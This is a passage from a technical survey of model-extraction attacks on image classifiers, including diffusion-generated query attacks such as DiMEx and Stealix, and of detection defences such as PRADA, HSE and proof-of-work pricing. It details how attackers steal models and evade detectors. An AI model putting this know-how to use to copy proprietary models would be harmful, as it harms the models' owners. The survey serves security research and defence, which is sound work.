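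$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat{\theta} - \theta),$$

where ε is now a learning rate. Suppose a weight in the permanent generator is 1.00, the temporary copy changes it to 1.20, and ε is 0.1. The permanent weight moves to 1.02, and the next round starts from there. If the next temporary copy lowers the weight by 0.20, the permanent one returns to 1.00. Changes that suit only one round largely cancel, while changes that many rounds have in common add up. Nguyen and colleagues call these common features meta-representations, but acknowledge that it is still unclear what exactly they are.

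MetaDFME and DisGUIDE also reduce forgetting by storing up to a million earlier images with their labels and retraining on some of them. MAZE uses the same technique, which raised its accuracy by 7.3% on average without using any queries. The next table shows the average accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copies in each quarter of a 10-million-query attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the attack | MetaDFME | DisGUIDE |
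|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 54.39% ± 5.50 | 41.90% ± 3.48 |
| Second quarter | 76.37% ± 0.46 | 61.20% ± 2.01 |
| Third quarter | 81.52% ± 0.25 | 73.40% ± 0.80 |
| Fourth quarter | 82.95% ± 0.35 | 80.94% ± 0.73 |

MetaDFME fluctuated more than DisGUIDE at first and less from the second quarter on. Its final accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE. Its lead was 10.3 points on MNIST, 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on SVHN.

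The intervals describe the average over a quarter, so an attacker who stops at a random moment faces a wider spread. If each round sends one batch of 256 images, the experimenters tested the substitute about 50 times per quarter. The last-quarter intervals then correspond to typical deviations of about 1.3 points for MetaDFME and 2.6 for DisGUIDE. By this estimate, DisGUIDE's fall to 51.4% in a quarter that averaged 73.4% was a rare event.

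MetaDFME's lead in final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less certain than its gain in speed. With one adaptation step instead of two, it ended at 81.0%, slightly below DisGUIDE, and with five steps it reached 83.2%. Nguyen and colleagues chose two steps after comparing these accuracies, which the attacker they assume couldn't do. The faster start would help any attacker with a small query budget, because MetaDFME reached about 75% after roughly 2 million queries.

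### What a query buys

A mutation in BAM and a forward difference in DFME both change an image at random and check whether a score has improved. Evolutionary search uses the result only to rank the candidate, and it discards a candidate that got worse. DFME also uses the size of the change, and a change for the worse is just as useful as an improvement because the attacker can reverse it. But BAM's much larger mutations would still work if scores were rounded coarsely enough to make DFME's estimates useless.

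The larger difference is that Black-Box Ripper starts every search again from random vectors, whereas DFME uses each estimated direction to update the generator's weights, which affects every later image. In an attack with 20 million queries, DFME uses about 5.7 million to estimate directions and the other 14.3 million to label one training image each. However, it has to train its generator from scratch, which an attacker can avoid by using one already trained on a large image collection.

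Each BAM query produces a training pair. The substitute trains only once, at the end, so it can't forget earlier images as the attack moves on. Using a generator that keeps changing loses this stability, but lets the images adapt to the substitute's current weaknesses.

The published results don't show which approach uses queries more efficiently. BAM easily beat DFME in Biton Dor and Mirsky's comparison, but DFME has done badly in several replications, and later data-free attacks need fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, MetaDFME reached 75% accuracy after about 2 million queries using only hard labels, close to BAM's 74.6% after about 0.8 million. However, the victims were different networks, with 95.6% accuracy for MetaDFME's and 82.5% for BAM's.

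## Queries drawn from pre-trained image generators

DFME's generator starts out producing static and improves only through the victim's answers. An attacker can skip that stage by using a public text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. This diffusion model starts from random noise, which serves as the latent vector, and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. The attacker's first query therefore looks like a photograph. An attacker who knows the names of the victim's classes can prompt for each one directly.

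The prompt also supplies a probable label for each image. An image generated from the prompt "a photo of a ship" most likely shows a ship, so the attacker can start training the copy before querying the victim model.

### Accuracy without any queries

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, measured how well this attack works. For each data set, they generated 200,000 pictures from prompts of the form "a photo of a [class name]" and shrank them to the victim's input size. They trained a substitute on these pictures, then sent the victim a class-balanced selection, querying each picture once, and continued training the substitute on the victim's answers. The victims in the table are ResNet-34 networks.

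| Data set | Victim | No queries | With hard labels | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | 93.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 150,000 queries | 79.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 72.3% |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 hard labels added only about one percentage point of accuracy. (One sentence in the paper gives 87% for this budget, but its tables give 81.5% to 81.8%.) Almost all of the accuracy came from the generator, so the result is closer to an independent classifier for the same ten classes than to a copy of this victim. During training without queries, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the victim rose for about five epochs and then declined while accuracy kept rising, so the later accuracy gains did not make the classifier a better stand-in for the victim.

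The victim model's outputs contributed more when they were soft labels and when the task was harder. Without the initial training on free images, the CIFAR-10 copy reached only 47.9%.

Shi and colleagues also tested MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries each, and the resulting copies stayed close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, since one round of DFME takes 1,792 queries. In a more useful comparison, the earlier attacks had up to 500,000 queries and still trailed by more than 20 points.

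### Adding noise until the answer changes

At the USENIX Security conference, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, presented an attack that uses the victim to refine the generated pictures. Their attacker also knows what the classes mean, and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a few hundred pictures per class and discard those that the victim assigns to a different class.
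2. Pick a picture and send noisy variants of it in batches, with more noise in each batch. Keep a batch if the victim still assigns every variant to the original class, and stop at the first batch in which one variant crosses the boundary.
3. Average the victim's answers within each class to find its centre. Remove pictures whose distance from another class's centre is unusually large or small, by more than three standard deviations.

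The last two columns of the table come from separate tests, one without the noisy variants and one with random noise in place of generated pictures.

| Data set | Victim | Copy | Agreement | No noisy variants | Random noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 67.2% | 38.3% |
| Skin cancer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 82.3% |

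On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on generated pictures came within 3 points of the 85.3% accuracy reached by a copy trained on the victim's own training data. The noisy variants contributed much of this accuracy. In a test with slightly fewer pictures, they raised the copy's accuracy from 67.2% to 80.6%. Ye and colleagues explain that generated pictures show their subject too distinctly, whereas real photographs are often less clear.

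The attack approaches the decision boundary, as BAM does, but discards the batch that crosses it. Every stored variant therefore has the same label as its parent. From these variants, the copy learns how far a class extends but not which class lies across the boundary. Keeping the last batch would have supplied that information without extra queries.

### Evolving the prompt

Class names help little if the attacker doesn't know them or the generator misunderstands them. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has one real image per class but no class names, and who receives only hard labels. It is a rare evolutionary successor to BAM, although it evolves prompts instead of images.

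For each class, the attack maintains ten sets of up to three images: the real image, a generated image that the victim assigned to the class, and one that it assigned to another class. The attacker uses a second public model, which compares text with images, to compute a prompt that matches the first two images but not the third. Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from the prompt, and the set's fitness is the share that the victim assigns to the class. The attack keeps the best set unchanged and replaces the others with new sets, which combine images from two good parent sets and sometimes swap one image for a random one.

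In one case, the real image for the class "person" also contained a prominent dog. The first prompt produced images of dogs and had a fitness of 0. After the attack used one of these images as a negative example, the next prompt reached a fitness of 1.

Averaging over ten pictures makes evolutionary search possible with hard labels. A single hard label is either right or wrong, but the average of ten gives a fitness of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The attacker also keeps all ten pictures for training. One generation takes 100 queries, so the main budget of 500 queries per class allows five generations.

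On CIFAR-10, the Stealix copy reached 49.6%, compared with 33.8% for prompts computed from the real image alone and 27.4% for class names. The class-name result is surprisingly low, since the class-name copy made by Shi and colleagues reached 47.9% with the same total of 5,000 hard labels and no training on free pictures. The two experiments used different generator settings and training, and Zhuang and colleagues chose not to tune the training for any attack. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that evolved prompts beat class names when the names are everyday words.

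### Bayesian optimisation in a slice of the latent space

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion instead of its prompts. Like BAM, it searches for images on which the victim is uncertain, but it measures uncertainty by the entropy of the victim's output.

The attacker searches using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the score of every untried point, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A rule called the acquisition function then picks the next point to try. One common rule adds twice the uncertainty to the predicted score and picks the point with the highest total. Suppose one point has a predicted entropy of 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.30. The totals are 1.00 and 1.30, so the attacker tries the second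 point, whose true score might be much higher than predicted.

A Gaussian process can't learn much about a space of many dimensions from a few thousand points, and the latent space here has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384. DiMEx therefore uses random embedding, which restricts the search to a thin slice. If the slice has ten dimensions, the attacker draws a random matrix A with 16,384 rows and ten columns, searches over lists θ of ten numbers, and converts each list into a latent vector by

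$$z = A\theta.$$

The slice stays fixed, so the search can't reach informative images outside it. Thesia and Suthar don't say how many dimensions they used.

Searching only for the most uncertain picture would also produce too few training images. The attacker therefore creates variants of each chosen z by adding small random changes, sends the pictures made from them to the victim and stores all the answers. From these variants, as from the mutated children in BAM, the substitute learns how the victim's answer changes around one point.

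Bayesian optimisation uses every past score to choose the next point, while evolutionary search only ranks the current population. Bayesian optimisation should therefore need fewer queries when the budget is a few thousand and a few directions in the latent space matter most. At 2,000 queries, BAM would still be sending its first population of 20,000 random images, and Black-Box Ripper would have at most 66 training images. With a budget of hundreds of thousands, the advantage probably shrinks or reverses, because the computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, while an evolutionary attack can score thousands of candidates at once and isn't confined to a slice of the latent space. Thesia and Suthar didn't compare DiMEx with any evolutionary attack, so these expectations are untested.

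Their description of the method also has a gap. They assume that the victim returns only hard labels, and the published algorithm computes entropy from the answer to z alone. A hard label puts all the weight on one class, so its entropy is always 0. Every point would get the same score, and the Gaussian process would have nothing to learn. The attacker could instead compute the entropy of the labels across a cloud of variants. If the victim labelled six of ten variants as cats and four as dogs, the entropy would be 0.67, just below the two-class maximum of 0.69.

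The paper doesn't mention a prompt either. Thesia and Suthar report that the first pictures sent to a house-number classifier already resemble digits, which is hard to explain without a prompt.

### DiMEx at three query budgets

The victims were ResNet-34 networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and the measure is agreement. Each cell gives the hard-label result for DiMEx, followed by the best result among Knockoff Nets, DFME and BESA. BESA is an attack for stealing encoders (networks that turn inputs into features) whose owners deliberately distort the outputs.

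| Data set | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% / 45.2% (Knockoff Nets) | 81.5% / 78.5% (BESA) | 92.4% / 94.1% (DFME) |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% / 35.4% (Knockoff Nets) | 68.9% / 66.7% (BESA) | 83.1% / 85.2% (DFME) |
| GTSRB | 55.4% / 44.5% (BESA) | 86.3% / 84.2% (BESA) | 96.1% / 97.2% (DFME) |
| STL-10 | 45.2% / 41.5% (Knockoff Nets) | 71.4% / 62.1% (Knockoff Nets) | 80.8% / 82.5% (BESA) |
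| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% / 15.0% (Knockoff Nets) | 45.0% / 35.0% (Knockoff Nets) | 59.4% / 55.0% (Knockoff Nets) |

DiMEx leads on all five data sets at 2,000 and 10,000 queries. At 100,000 queries, it trails on four by 1 to 2 points and leads only on CIFAR-100. The pattern is the same with soft labels. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a good generator helps mainly at the start, and that attacks adapted to the victim catch up later.

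However, the DFME figures in the DiMEx comparison are hard to believe. They show DFME reaching 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard labels, whereas Truong and colleagues needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy, even with soft labels. When Zhuang and colleagues ran DFME with 20 million queries, it reached 87.4% accuracy with soft labels, close to the original 88.1%, but only 23.7% with hard labels, because its gradient estimates fail on them. A copy with 23.7% accuracy could agree with their victim on at most about 30% of test images.

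The early figures for DFME are just as odd. With its published settings, DFME would complete one round of training in 2,000 queries and five in 10,000. Thesia and Suthar report 25.1% and 62.3% agreement at those query counts, whereas Shi and colleagues measured about 10.5% accuracy after 5,000 queries. Starting the substitute from pre-trained weights might explain part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

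The paper is also a preprint that reports single results without any measure of variation. Eight of its twelve hard-label figures for CIFAR-100 are whole percentages, although only one or two would be expected if the results were rounded to one decimal place. The text expands BESA as "Black-box Extraction of Side-channel Features", but the paper's own reference list gives the title as *Boosting Encoder Stealing Attack with Perturbation Recovery*, and the list names the wrong co-authors for DisGUIDE. Faulty references don't make the measurements wrong, but together with the DFME figures they are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on any of the rankings.

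Even if the DiMEx results are correct, they are weak for an attacker who knows the class names. DiMEx reached 41.5% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 queries, while the pictures Shi and colleagues generated from class names gave 80.6% accuracy before any queries.

### Whether the attacks are data-free

Thesia and Suthar, Shi and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues call their attacks data-free because the attacker collects no images, although the generator has learned from an enormous number of them. Ye and colleagues base their method on this, arguing that the generator's training data very probably cover the victim's domain. Shi and colleagues' result of 80.6% without queries supports that argument, because this knowledge of the ten classes can't have come from the victim.

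The attacks are therefore data-free for the attacker, but not in the same sense as MAZE and DFME, which start with an untrained generator. When the victim recognises everyday objects, Stable Diffusion is better seen as a very large, searchable collection of proxy data, so Knockoff Nets is the fairer baseline for DiMEx. At 2,000 queries, DiMEx reportedly leads Knockoff Nets by 4 to 13 points and DFME by 15 to 33.

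Because the generators might have been trained on images from the public test sets, Ye and colleagues built a new test set, PET, from videos of cats, dogs and birds. Their copy of a PET classifier reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement, which makes it unlikely that the attack depends on memorised test images. But the generator had surely been trained on many other images of cats, dogs and birds, so PET can't show how well the attack works in a domain absent from the generator's training data.

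### Satellite, medical and industrial images

Zhuang and colleagues also tested less familiar material by attacking a land-use classifier trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. Prompts made from class names tend to produce ordinary photographs instead of views from above, and the resulting copy was 51.2% accurate. Stealix's copy reached 65.9%, while a copy trained on the victim's own images reached 95.6%.

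Describing the viewpoint in words did not solve the problem. The victim classified pictures from the prompt "an aerial view of a residential area" as residential only 8.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for an evolved prompt. Prompts computed from the real image alone had already given 60.1%, so evolution was not the main reason for the better copy. In an unusual domain, one real image per class may therefore help an attacker more than a clever search.

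A generator can also lack material because its developers excluded it. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a public classifier for sexual content. Class-name prompts failed to produce images of the explicit class, and the copy did no better than guessing. Stealix reached 73.0%, compared with 92.0% for the victim.

Ye and colleagues copied a skin-cancer classifier with 92.3% accuracy, and their copy reached 90.1%. This is limited evidence that medical classifiers are easy to copy, because the victim only had to separate two classes and random noise alone gave a copy with 82.3% accuracy. Generated skin pictures without noisy variants did slightly worse than noise alone. The final 90.1% may therefore be due more to exploring the decision boundary than to how well the generator represents skin disease. Zhuang and colleagues also tested two medical data sets, and present the results as showing the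 difficulties of using a generator that represents the domain poorly.

None of these studies attacked a classifier for industrial inspection. Thesia and Suthar say that medical and industrial imaging lack suitable photographs, but they tested DiMEx only on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. A classifier that sorts hairline cracks in one company's castings would be a harder target, because the differences between cracks may be too small to describe in a prompt, or missing from the part of latent space that DiMEx searches. Black-Box Ripper copied a monkey classifier using a generator of human portraits, which shows that an unsuitable generator can still be useful if the search can recombine its textures. Whether this extends to cracks in metal or shadows on an X-ray is unknown.

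## PRADA and other ways to recognise an attack from its queries

The attacks described so far send the victim between a few hundred and many millions of queries, and the model's owner sees every one. A single image rarely identifies an attacker, since honest customers also send blurred photographs and odd objects. A long series is more revealing, because the attacker chooses each image to learn about the model from its answer, and this can leave a pattern that ordinary customers don't produce.

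### A normality test on distances

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built PRADA, which they describe as the first generic detector of extraction attacks on neural networks. For each customer, PRADA measures how far each new query is from that customer's earlier ones. It needs no information about the model's design or training data.

The method relies on a fact of geometry. The distances between randomly chosen points in a box roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expect the images of an ordinary customer to behave similarly. An attacker who makes new images by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size produces many distances of nearly the same length, which appear as a spike. For each new image x, PRADA does the following:

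1. Note the class c that the victim assigns to x.
2. Measure the distance from x to every stored image of class c, and add the smallest of these distances to a list D.
3. Store x as well, if that smallest distance exceeds a threshold $T_c$. The threshold is the mean minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances recorded for the images already stored, and it never falls.
4. Once D has more than 100 entries, drop those more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculate how well the rest fit a normal distribution.
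5. Raise an alarm if the fit is below a limit δ, which the owner sets.

The third step saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates. Suppose the first image of a class enters the store with a distance of 0, the second is 8 away from it, and the third is 7 from its nearest neighbour. The mean of these distances is 5 and the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the threshold is 1.4. A fourth image 0.5 from the third adds 0.5 to the list D, but PRADA doesn't store the image.

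The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the i-th smallest distance, $\bar{x}$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ reflect the values one would expect in a normal sample of the same size. W is close to 1 for a good fit. For five values the constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. The distances 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 then give 9.87/10, or 0.99. The distances 5, 5, 5, 12 and 12, which form two clumps, give 40.2/58.8, or 0.68. Juuti and colleagues used limits between 0.87 and 0.96.

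### What PRADA caught

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against four attacks on classifiers for MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs. The line-search attack, by Tramèr and colleagues, starts with random pixels, then searches between earlier queries for points near the substitute's decision boundary. The other three start with ten real images per class and alter them. An attack by Papernot and colleagues uses the substitute's gradient to move each image a fixed step away from its class. Juuti and colleagues added a version that moves each image towards a randomly chosen class, and another that shifts its colours.

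The PRADA paper measured false alarms by simulating 30 honest customers, each sending 6,000 queries. Some customers sent images from the data sets, some sent similar digits from the US postal service or similar signs from Belgium, and some sent random pixels. The false-alarm rate is the share of blocks of 50 queries that contained at least one alarm. The other rows give the number of queries an attacker had sent when the alarm came.

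| | Digits, δ = 0.95 | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.90 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Line search | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Steps away from class | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| Steps to random class | 140 | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| Colour shifts | – | – | 550 | 480 | 440 |

PRADA caught most attacks soon after they switched from their starting images to artificial ones. The switch came after 100 queries for the digits, 430 for the signs and 5,000 for the line search. PRADA missed one attack on the signs at the lower limits because the spacing of the altered images happened to resemble that of real photographs.

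Even an early alarm can come too late to prevent copying. With 100 real digits and well-chosen training settings, the attacker had a copy with 82.9% agreement with the victim before sending any artificial images. The full attack of 102,400 queries raised this to 97.9%. An alarm after 130 queries would have made more difference to adversarial examples. The success rate of those designed to make the victim choose a particular wrong class rose from 6.5% at the start of the attack to 39.3% at the end.

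The false-alarm figures are also less reassuring than they look. Juuti and colleagues chose limits that gave no false alarms on the same simulated customers, so the zeros are partly a result of that choice. The 0.6% applies to each block of 50 queries, and a customer who sends 6,000 queries has 120 blocks. If false alarms occurred independently in each block, about half of such customers would trigger at least one.

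Some legitimate traffic is especially hard to tell from an attack. A self-driving car photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches, so its images come in tight groups. When Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 series of 30 pictures, the limit of 0.94 caused many false alarms. The 0.1% in the table excludes these series. Of the three limits, only 0.94 let PRADA catch all four attacks on the signs, so the owner of such a service would have to accept either missed attacks or interrupted customers. Juuti and colleagues doubt that PRADA can be reliably deployed everywhere.

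Memory is a smaller problem. Tracking a customer who sent 6,000 traffic-sign images took about 30 megabytes, so tracking a few hundred customers at a time would take several gigabytes.

### Photographs and evolved images

PRADA has difficulty detecting attacks that send unaltered photographs, because the distances between these photographs resemble those between benign queries. *D-ADD* (2025) reports simulations of Knockoff Nets in which CIFAR-100 pictures were sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier and clothing pictures to a digit classifier, and concludes that PRADA is unsuitable against this attack. A later detector targets photographs from outside the victim's domain, but *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) points out that it assumes the model's owner has examples of the attacker's data.

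*D-ADD* also lists DFME among the attacks for which PRADA is unsuitable. This is surprising, because one in seven of DFME's queries is a near-copy of an earlier one, sent to estimate a gradient. These near-copies should produce a clear spike near zero in the distances PRADA measures.

Evolved images should leave traces too, since every mutated image has a parent among the earlier queries. For Black-Box Ripper, the distances between latent vectors can be calculated from its published settings. Mutation adds noise with variance 1 to each of the d coordinates, so a mutated vector lies about √d from its parent. Starting vectors have coordinates drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, which gives each coordinate variance 3. The difference between two such coordinates has variance 6, so two starting vectors lie about √(6d) apart, or 2.4 times as far. If d is 100, the two distances are about 10 and 24.5,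 with typical deviations of only about 0.7 and 1.4. A list containing both kinds of distance would have two separate peaks, and a normality test would easily reject it.

This pattern is calculated rather than measured, and it describes vectors that the owner never sees, whereas PRADA compares pixels. A generator usually turns similar vectors into similar images, so some of the pattern should survive, but the peaks will blur because the same step can change one image greatly and another hardly at all. The generator may also produce nearly the same image from two distant vectors. The pattern would be clearest in long searches, since a search that runs for all ten generations sends 30 random images and 200 mutated ones, while one that succeeds at once sends only random images.

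BAM works on the pixels themselves, so the calculation applies to it more directly. Its first 20,000 queries are random noise, and Juuti and colleagues' honest customers who sent random pixels caused no false alarms at high limits. In the second population, each image is only about a seventh as far from its parent as two unrelated noise images are from each other. PRADA would at first discard these short distances as outliers. By a rough calculation, they would become too common to discard within a few thousand more queries, when BAM had used less than 4% of a budget of 600,000. The same delay may explain why the alarm against the line search on MNIST came 560 queries after that attack stopped sending random pixels.

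These estimates don't replace a test on evolved queries. Juuti and colleagues published PRADA before either evolutionary attack existed, and their later comparisons with other attacks don't include evolved queries. The experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues and of Thesia and Suthar, whose defences appear below, don't include them either.

### Following the order of the queries

The DiMEx attack queries its target with images from Stable Diffusion, which Thesia and Suthar argue resemble photographs too closely for PRADA to detect. In the same paper, they propose a detector, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), which makes two checks.

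The first check is applied to each image separately. The owner trains several small classifiers on different parts of the training data and counts how many give the same class as the main model. If three out of five agree, the consensus score is 0.6. HSE flags the query if the score is below a set limit. The reasoning is that an attacker searching for the main model's decision boundary will find images on which the smaller models disagree with it.

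The second check tests whether successive queries keep moving in the same direction. For each query, HSE records the main model's features $h_t$ from its second-to-last layer and computes the displacement from the previous query, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. It then averages the cosine of the angle between successive displacements over the most recent queries. Features of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) give two displacements in the same direction and a cosine of 1. If the third query's features are (0, 0) instead, the cosine is −1. Thesia and Suthar expect the average to be near 0 for honest customers and positive for an attacker who keeps improving the images in one direction.

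They tested HSE against DiMEx on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 68.2% | 3.5% | 27.0 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| HSE, consensus only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| HSE, direction only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| HSE, both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

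HSE cut the attack's success from 84.9% to 21.6%, while PRADA left it at 61.2%. If each check had reduced success by the same proportion when combined as it did alone, the two together would have left about 27%, so they seem to complement each other slightly.

These numbers are hard to interpret, because Thesia and Suthar don't define attack success. It can't simply be agreement, which reached at most 83.1% for DiMEx on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. Their comparison of attacks does include 84.9%, but as the result for BESA. They also give no false-alarm rate, and a 1.4% loss of accuracy doesn't show how many honest customers HSE would interrupt.

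The expected score of about 0 for honest customers also seems to be wrong. Thesia and Suthar assume that honest queries are independent of each other. Two successive displacements share a query, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. If the features have total variance s², the expected dot product of the two displacements is −s² and each has an expected squared length of 2s², so the cosine averages about −0.5. An average near 0 would be right for a random walk, in which each query is an independent step from the last one.

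An owner could correct for this by choosing a different limit. It is harder to explain why the check catches DiMEx, which sends clouds of random variants around one latent vector. The variants within a cloud are independent, so their score should also be about −0.5. Only the moves between clouds could show a steady direction, but Bayesian optimisation often jumps to an unexplored region instead of continuing along a path. Thesia and Suthar publish no scores for either kind of traffic that would resolve this question.

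The same problem would arise with evolutionary attacks. BAM's population moves towards the boundary from one generation to the next, but two neighbouring queries within a generation usually have different parents, so a detector would have to compare whole generations to find the movement. Legitimate queries can also move in a steady direction, for example when they come from a car driving towards a road sign. The consensus check looks more promising against BAM, because BAM's fitness function favours inputs with uncertain classifications, and the smaller models should disagree on those.

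Thesia and Suthar published the only test of HSE, which covered one attack and one data set. Given the doubts about their other measurements, the fall to 21.6% needs independent replication before an owner relies on it.

### Making revealing queries expensive

Dziedzic and colleagues propose giving every customer the correct answer, but only after the customer solves a computational puzzle, which gets harder as their queries reveal more about the model. This avoids having to choose between blocking a customer and doing nothing.

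The puzzles come from HashCash, a scheme that Bitcoin also uses. They rely on a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed number of bits. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer must find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole string begin with $k$ zeros. No shortcut is known, so the computer tries one ending after another, $2^k$ on average. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each additional zero doubles that number. The server computes only one hash to check the solution.

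To estimate what a query reveals, the owner divides the training data among many separate models, called teachers, and has them vote on the image. Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 teachers for CIFAR-10 and 250 for the smaller tasks. The calculation comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer discloses about the data behind it. It adds random noise of strength σ to the votes and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. If $n_{i^*}$ teachers vote for the leading class and $n_i$ for class i, this probability is roughly

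$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where erfc is a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from zero. With σ = 2, a vote of 48 to 2 gives a probability of practically zero, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24. Near-unanimous votes are cheap and divided ones are expensive. HSE's consensus check uses disagreement between models in much the same way, but to flag a query instead of pricing it.

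The server adds up each customer's costs and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would reach after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. The table shows how many times longer querying took with the puzzles than without, calculated from the times Dziedzic and colleagues report.

| Who sends the queries | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
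|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Attacker with images from the victim's domain | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Attacker who alters a few real images | 1.24 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
| Knockoff Nets, random photographs | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| DFME | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

Ordinary users waited at most 23% longer, well below the twofold increase that Dziedzic and colleagues set as acceptable. Knockoff Nets took 40 to 289 times as long. DFME slowed by a smaller factor, but its millions of queries already took a long time. Its attack on CIFAR-10 went from under four days to 34 days.

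Knockoff Nets takes many times longer, but the delay is still not a large obstacle. With 30,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier, the time rose from about eight minutes to 24 hours, and the attacker still got a copy that was 87.8% accurate. An attacker with faster or more computers would wait less.

The second row of the table shows a more basic weakness. An attacker with unlabelled images from the victim's domain used 8,000 queries and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. This produced the most accurate CIFAR-10 copy in the comparison (91.7%) with the same overhead as an ordinary user. The defence therefore imposes the least overhead on the attacker with the best data. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence without this weakness, most existing defences rely on an attacker's queries coming from outside the victim's domain.

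The exponentially growing delay could also affect honest customers. On CIFAR-10, the version of Knockoff Nets that chooses its photographs adaptively had a total cost only 11% above the ordinary user's, yet took 159 times as long. The attacker who altered a few real images was 2% above and took 1.35 times as long. Dziedzic and colleagues simulated ordinary users by drawing images at random from the same collection as the victim's training data. A real customer whose photographs came from an unusual camera or were taken in bad weather might well exceed the expected cost by 11%, and the experiments don't show how often this would happen.

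Evolutionary attacks would probably be penalised heavily. The teachers should disagree on the images BAM uses, since the victim gives no clear answer on them either. Black-Box Ripper has to send many unsuccessful images before it finds one that the victim classifies confidently, and 50 separately trained teachers may not agree on that image. Pictures that Stable Diffusion makes from class names look more like the victim's own data and might be penalised little more than ordinary queries.

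Attackers can also adapt to a defence they know about. Juuti and colleagues estimate that avoiding PRADA's alarm would take at least three to ten additional queries for each useful one, and several simple attempts to avoid it failed. Dziedzic and colleagues tested two attackers who favoured queries that their defence rated as revealing little. One got a less accurate copy in most cases, and the other gained little because queries from the victim's domain all had about the same rating.

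Attackers who use many accounts are a more general problem for defences that keep a record of each customer. Juuti and colleagues concede that enough accounts would defeat PRADA. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query separately, so that dividing queries among accounts would save nothing, but they leave building and testing this to future work.

### Queries that no efficient observer can recognise

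A better detector might close some of these gaps, but for certain kinds of model there is a limit to what any detector can do. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) ask whether a learner who queries an unknown function can find out more about it than an observer who sees every query and answer.

Their definition requires the learner to end up, with high probability, with a model almost as good as the best one in a chosen class. It also requires an efficient program, called a simulator, that can use random examples alone to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. The observer therefore learns nothing from the queries beyond what random examples would have shown. The definition is only interesting for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

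Parity functions are the simplest case. A parity function takes a string of bits, adds up those at certain secret positions, and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose the string has four bits and the secret positions are the first and third. A learner can send 1000, and the answer 1 shows that the first position is one of the secret ones. Four such queries reveal the whole function, but an observer would recognise them at once and learn the function too.

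A covert learner hides its query by adding random examples to it. Suppose the learner already has the random examples 0110 and 1101, both with the answer 1. Adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the mask 1011, and adding the mask to the query 1000 gives 0011. The learner sends 0011 and receives the answer 1. The answers to the two random examples add up to 0, and subtracting this from the received answer leaves 1, the answer to the hidden query 1000.

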